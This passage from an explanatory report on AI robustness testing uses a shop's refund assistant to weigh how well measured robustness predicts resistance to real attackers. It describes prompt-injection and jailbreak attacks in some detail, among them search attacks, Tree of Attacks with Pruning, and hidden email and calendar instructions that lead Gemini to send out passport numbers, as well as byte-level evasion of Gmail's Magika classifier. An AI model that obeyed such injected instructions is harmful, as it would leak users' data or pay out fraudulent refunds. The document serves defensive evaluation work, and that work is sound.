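| At most $40 per order without approval | A large loss from one email | An attacker with many orders |
| After three refused conversations, the order goes to an employee | Endless attempts | An attacker with many orders |
| At most $500 a day in automatic refunds | A large total loss | An attacker can use up the allowance and make genuine customers wait |
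| An employee approves anything larger | Expensive mistakes | A rushed employee may approve everything |

The second limit counts conversations per order because an attacker can create new email addresses for free, while each new order requires a purchase. Three attempts at a 1% success rate have about a 3% chance of producing a refund. With refunds capped at $40, the attacker can expect to gain about $1.20 per order, which hardly justifies writing up to 15 emails. The daily limit doesn't depend on the estimated success rate, so it protects the shop even if the test was badly wrong.

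Employees should use the order record and the written policy to decide whether to approve a refund. If they rely on the assistant's summary, an attacker who has fooled the assistant may fool them too.

On these terms, the shop should release the assistant. Before it does, the tester should confirm that the payment system blocks a refund of $41, a second $40 refund on the same order and any refund that would take the day's total above $500. The shop should repeat the attack tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. It should also treat a higher refund limit as a new release, because the payment system blocked nine of the 15 refunds that the assistant tried to make in the first round of tests.

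## How well measured robustness predicts resistance to real attackers

The shop released its refund assistant after 300 test conversations without a forbidden refund. Someone might conclude from this that known attacks fail on the assistant, that the new version is stronger than the old one, or that a determined attacker will fail. Each conclusion needs different evidence. One run can show that particular attacks failed. Saying the new version is stronger also assumes that it would still rank higher under different attacks. Saying a determined attacker will fail is a prediction about people who haven't started yet and can choose their own methods.

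The most direct check would be to score many systems with a toolkit before release and then count how many of them attackers break. Researchers have done parts of this. Some ran fixed attacks and stronger ones on the same targets, and others asked companies how much access outsiders really have.

### Defences that failed against stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with stored prompts or generic attacks not adapted to the defence. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Athalye and colleagues had a similar result with image classifiers seven years earlier.

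One of the new methods, the search attack, works much like PyRIT's attacking model. A language model rewrites earlier attempts, the target responds, and a second model rates the result from 1 to 10. The search keeps the promising attempts and rewrites them, for up to 800 queries per scenario.

The researchers ran this search and a fixed prompt-injection template on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains hidden instructions. They used 80 scenarios and 32 combinations of model and defence (four models, each with no defence or one of seven). Grouping their results by the fixed attack's success rate gives this:

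| Fixed attack's success rate | Combinations | Search attack's success rate | Average for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47% to 89% | 69% |
| 1% to 6% | 7 | 61% to 99% | 89% |
| 15% to 35% | 13 | 82% to 100% | 95% |

Even where the fixed attack never worked, the search found a working text in about two-thirds of scenarios. Some of that gap comes from the number of tries, because the fixed attack used one template, while the search could make up to 800 queries and needed only one success. But when the search succeeded, it usually did so early, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the combination.

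In the table, lower scores on the fixed attack also go with lower scores on the search, which suggests that the fixed attack is somewhat useful for ranking. A harder test is to compare two options for the same model, such as a filter and no filter. The 32 combinations contain 112 such pairs. In 35 of them, both options scored the same on the fixed attack. In the other 77, the option that did better against the fixed attack also did better against the search 52 times (68%), did worse 21 times and tied four times. This is better than guessing, but not by much. Many of the 21 reversals are differences of a few percentage points and could be due to chance.

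GPT-5 Mini accounts for 28 of the 35 ties. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so the fixed test could not have helped a company choose a defence for that model. The search succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

A fixed test can also show an improvement that isn't there. Spotlighting is a defence that marks some of the text with special symbols so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material. On one model, it cut the fixed attack's success rate from 5% to 1%, but the search's success rate rose from 96% to 99%.

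These results don't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences, where an agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the study's scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks. The refund assistant, for example, has to read a customer's email before deciding whether to pay.

The researchers also gave their attacks generous resources, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Against filters, the search used the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop would not have. Knowing how a defence worked helped too. Against a defence called MELON on one model, the success rate was 95% when the attacker had its full details and 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it, which is still too high to rely on secrecy.

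### Gemini against old and new attacks

Google compared old and new attacks on its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario close to the shop's. An attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, and the user asks Gemini to summarise it. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the attacker the user's private data, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the data or the earlier conversation, so the researchers tuned each attack on one set of invented conversations and tested it on another.

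They first reused attacks they had tuned on Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. They then tuned new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number, with each attack tuned on the model it was used against.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
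|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (one model writes, another criticises) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

All six attack success rates fell, by an average of 47 percentage points, so the old attacks had correctly shown that Gemini 2.5 was stronger, but they had greatly understated the remaining risk. An attacker will use whichever method works best, and the calendar attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time with Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Google's training had included the email function but not the calendar one, which may be why the calendar attack's success rate fell so little.

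Different tasks may explain part of the gap between 18% and 94.6%, because the 1,799 prompts covered five tools and three kinds of private data, while the table covers two tools and one kind. All the figures are for the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. Still, Shi and colleagues say they would have reached the wrong conclusion about Gemini 2.5 if they had stopped after the old attacks. This is more believable because Google had no commercial reason to publish it.

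Tuning an attack to a defence doesn't always make the attack stronger. The same team tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each, and the tuned attack did worse than the untuned one in eight of the 24 cases. They suspect that some defences give the attacker's search a poor signal without stopping the best attacks, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. A tester should run both versions and keep the result that is worse for the defence.

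One defence that held up fairly well was a warning near the end of the prompt telling Gemini not to reveal private information. It limited Tree of Attacks with Pruning to a success rate of 10.8% in the calendar scenario on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an assistant to share their details, and the researchers think this defence may work only against simple attacks that need a single extra action.

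### A public contest

*The Attacker Moves Second* also included an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote hidden instructions for AgentDojo's agents, learned at once whether each attempt had worked, and beat every challenge.

In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare the contest with their search attack, the participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. The comparison favored the participants, because it pooled the successes of hundreds of people, while the search ran only once per scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. In this small sample, the search was therefore about as good as a capable individual, but a crowd could still find attacks that it missed.

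The contest's success rates per submission were often very low. In one challenge, the agent's software repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, a defence known as prompt sandwiching. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, well below the shop's limit of 1% per attempt. If each submission had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 63% after 500 submissions and 95% after 1,500.

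A system could therefore pass the shop's test and still fail in a contest of this size. But the participants had some advantages over a stranger attacking by email. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and nobody blocked them after three failures.

Contest figures are much less useful for comparing versions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with one called PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help an attacker. More likely, the two challenges drew different people, or some participants kept submitting shorter versions of a text that already worked, since shorter texts earned more points.

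### The file-type classifier in Gmail

Testers can also get a misleading result by attacking the wrong part of a system. Running Gmail's most advanced malware detectors on every attachment would take too much computation, so Gmail first looks for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One of its file-type classifiers is a neural network called Magika. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Magika rather than on the scanners. If Gmail sends a malicious PDF to the scanner for Windows programs, that scanner may find nothing wrong with it.

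The attackers had white-box access because Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same weights as the public copy. They used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90% of files across seven common formats, and changing more fooled it on every file.

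With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's prediction. Removing the extension makes the attack less practical because some computers won't know how to open the file, although Ubuntu did. The full attack was also demonstrated only once, while the 90% figure comes from testing many files against Magika alone.

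A robustness test of Magika would have shown that a few bytes could change its answer, but not that the file extension sometimes makes its answer irrelevant. A test of the PDF scanner alone would not have revealed the problem at all.

The researchers tried several defences for the version inside Gmail. Google would keep that version's weights secret, so an attacker would have to build examples on substitute models and hope they also worked on the real one.

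| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same design with a different random seed | Success with 10 changed bytes fell from 90% to 35%, then rose as the attacker trained more substitutes | Little or no loss of accuracy |
| Adversarial training | Resisted small changes, but larger ones than those used in training nearly always succeeded | Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when trained on 10-byte changes, and below 90% with 15 |
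| Scramble the input with a secret key before classifying it | 50 changed bytes succeeded only 20% of the time | Under a microsecond per file and a small loss of accuracy |

The last defence uses one round of a standard encryption method, and the researchers tested it against an attacker with 512 substitute models. Google has put this defence into Gmail. An attacker could still succeed by obtaining both the key and the weights, or by sending the live system enough queries.

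The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of the attacker's effort here, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so a malware author can change a thousand as easily as ten, and even random changes fooled the defended classifier once there were enough of them. A 20% success rate may also be enough for someone who sends many different files. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, and the result is better evidence that they achieved this than it is for any claim about determined attackers.

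### Methods and access outside the laboratory

Gmail's researchers used gradients, but there is little evidence that criminals do. Apruzzese and colleagues made this point in "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify an attacker who had used gradients to build a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or freely query it, so the practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. The argument also supports that paper's own recommendation, which is to do without costly defences.

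Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues accept that documented cases of gradient-based attacks are rare, and repeat the common explanation that calculating gradients is seldom an attacker's easiest option. Someone who needs to fool an image classifier can instead change the contrast or keep trying pictures until one gets through. But the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare, because a picture that gets past a filter doesn't show how its maker chose the changes, and most victims have no reason to investigate.

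The second threat model, which includes crops and captions, is therefore at least as important for the upload screener as the pixel budget, since most uploaders will try those edits first.

Whether an attack works in practice depends on the attacker's access as well as the method. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% reported enough access for attacks that don't need the model. The paper also compared the number of queries respondents said an outsider could make with the minimum needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion.

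| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the papers fall in the range that practitioners reported least often, excluding the highest range. This mismatch is less serious than it sounds, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of the practitioners (the sum of the last three rows) ran systems that would allow such an attack. HopSkipJump needs 5,000 or more queries per picture, so somewhat fewer systems would allow it.

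Poisoning research makes similar assumptions. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 used attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, while fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that much of their data from public sources. But 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and someone who tampers with such a model before the company downloads it doesn't need access to the company's data.

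The survey has some important gaps. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts. They left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about assistants like the shop's. They also asked about the access that companies allow, so the figures wouldn't include the leaked copy in the screener's threat model. The exceptions make up 4.1% of models but could account for more than 4.1% of the risk, because one of them may be as widely used as Gmail.

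### When a more robust model is worth having

A robustness score measures how often attempted attacks succeed, but not how many people will attempt them or how much damage a successful attack will do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that most companies should not pay for a robust model, because attacks are rare and other safeguards are better value.

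Their argument uses a simple model. An ordinary classifier has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it. A robust classifier loses $z$ in accuracy but makes no more mistakes on attacks than on anything else. Switching to it prevents mistakes on a share $p(A-z)$ of inputs and adds mistakes on a share $(1-p)z$. If all mistakes cost the same, the two are equal when

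$$p(A - z) = (1-p)z, \quad \text{so} \quad z = pA.$$

When the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier is the better choice only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, a drop of less than 0.95 percentage points. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy by more than that.

The result changes a great deal if a successful attack is worse than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues themselves point out. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will not. If each successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy becomes

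$$z = \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}.$$

With $k = 20$ and the other numbers unchanged, $z$ is about 16 percentage points, and a robust model looks well worth using. But the formula overstates the model's advantage, because it assumes that attacks get no special advantage against it and leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Their broad recommendation is therefore reasonable for a company that faces few attacks with small losses. It doesn't follow for a company that has never estimated $p$ or $k$, which no toolkit will do for it.

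Changing the rest of the system can take less work than changing the model. For example, signing data cryptographically makes it harder for someone to add poisoned data to a training set. The shop's refund limits similarly reduce $k$ without making the assistant harder to fool.

### Cheaper attacks

The claim that real attackers use simple methods was more convincing when strong attacks required a specialist. Shi and colleagues report that developing a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. Software tunes this kind of attack, so an attacker with an account needs little expertise.

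Evidence from 2026 varies by model. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheaply on two leading models, but none on two others after spending at least 50 times as much. A difference that large is enough to affect which targets a thief chooses, although a new technique might be much cheaper than the known ones FAR.AI tried, and a jailbreak isn't the same as stealing a refund. NVIDIA's figures for AgentBreaker suggest that an attacker's costs can also fall quickly once somebody has trained a small model for the job.

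The shop's estimate that an attacker can expect to gain only about $1.20 per order is far too low if the attacker can tune an email cheaply in advance. An attacker who finds out which model the assistant uses could spend $10 tuning an email on their own copy of a similar assistant until it nearly always works. The expected gain would then be close to $40 per order. The limit of three refused conversations wouldn't stop this attacker, so the shop's only remaining protection would be the daily limit of $500.

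To find out how realistic this is, the shop can give a tester the same $10 and the same access. The owner would learn more about what a thief would probably decide from a result such as "no working email after $500 of effort" than from another 300 conversations using an old technique.

### Two public failures

Some well-known failures needed no sophisticated attack, and a normal toolkit run could have missed them. Raff and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so the model that posted those messages was different from the one Microsoft had launched.

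A scan of Tay before launch would have tested the chatbot before users had taught it anything. Even an adaptive attack could have missed the problem if the tester reset the chatbot before each conversation, as the shop's tester does. A system with memory needs another test, in which hostile users hold many conversations with it without a reset and then an innocent user asks an ordinary question. PyRIT can supply the hostile conversations, but only if the threat model includes attackers who can change what the system remembers.

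The other example is a Google image classifier that labelled two Black people as gorillas. Their photographs were not adversarial examples. An evasion attack usually starts with pictures that the classifier labels correctly, so it does not find pictures that the classifier already gets wrong. Testing accuracy on photographs of many different people could have exposed this error without a robustness toolkit.

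### What each kind of score can justify

If an attack within the threat model succeeds and the scorer is right, the model has a weakness, regardless of how other attacks perform. A good robustness result supports a narrower claim, which depends on how the tester obtained it.

| Good result | What it can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed scan with no hits | Saying that these stored attacks failed on this version, with these settings | Saying that reworded attacks would fail |
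| A better score on the same fixed scan | Saying that the new version is better against those attacks, and perhaps against others | Quoting the size of the improvement as the fall in risk |
| A lower success rate when the tester tunes attacks on each version | Calling one version stronger against that kind of attacker | Ranking it against a product that someone else tested differently |
| High robust accuracy after adaptive white-box attacks | Expecting most attackers with the same budget to struggle | Assuming anything about crops, captions or other changes outside the budget |
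| A contest that nobody wins | Believing that a break costs more than the prizes were worth to the people who tried | Expecting the same after the model or the prize changes |
| A certificate | Ruling out every change within the budget, for the certified inputs | Trusting the parts of the system that the certificate doesn't cover |

Only the certificate supports a claim that a determined attacker will fail, and it covers only changes within a set limit that real attackers don't have to respect. Nobody has such a certificate for a language model that reads email. The shop can say that one technique, used by one attacking model, produces a forbidden refund in fewer than 1% of independent conversations. It should not tell its insurer that the assistant is safe from theft, and it should set aside money on the assumption that somebody will occasionally take the full $500 in a day.
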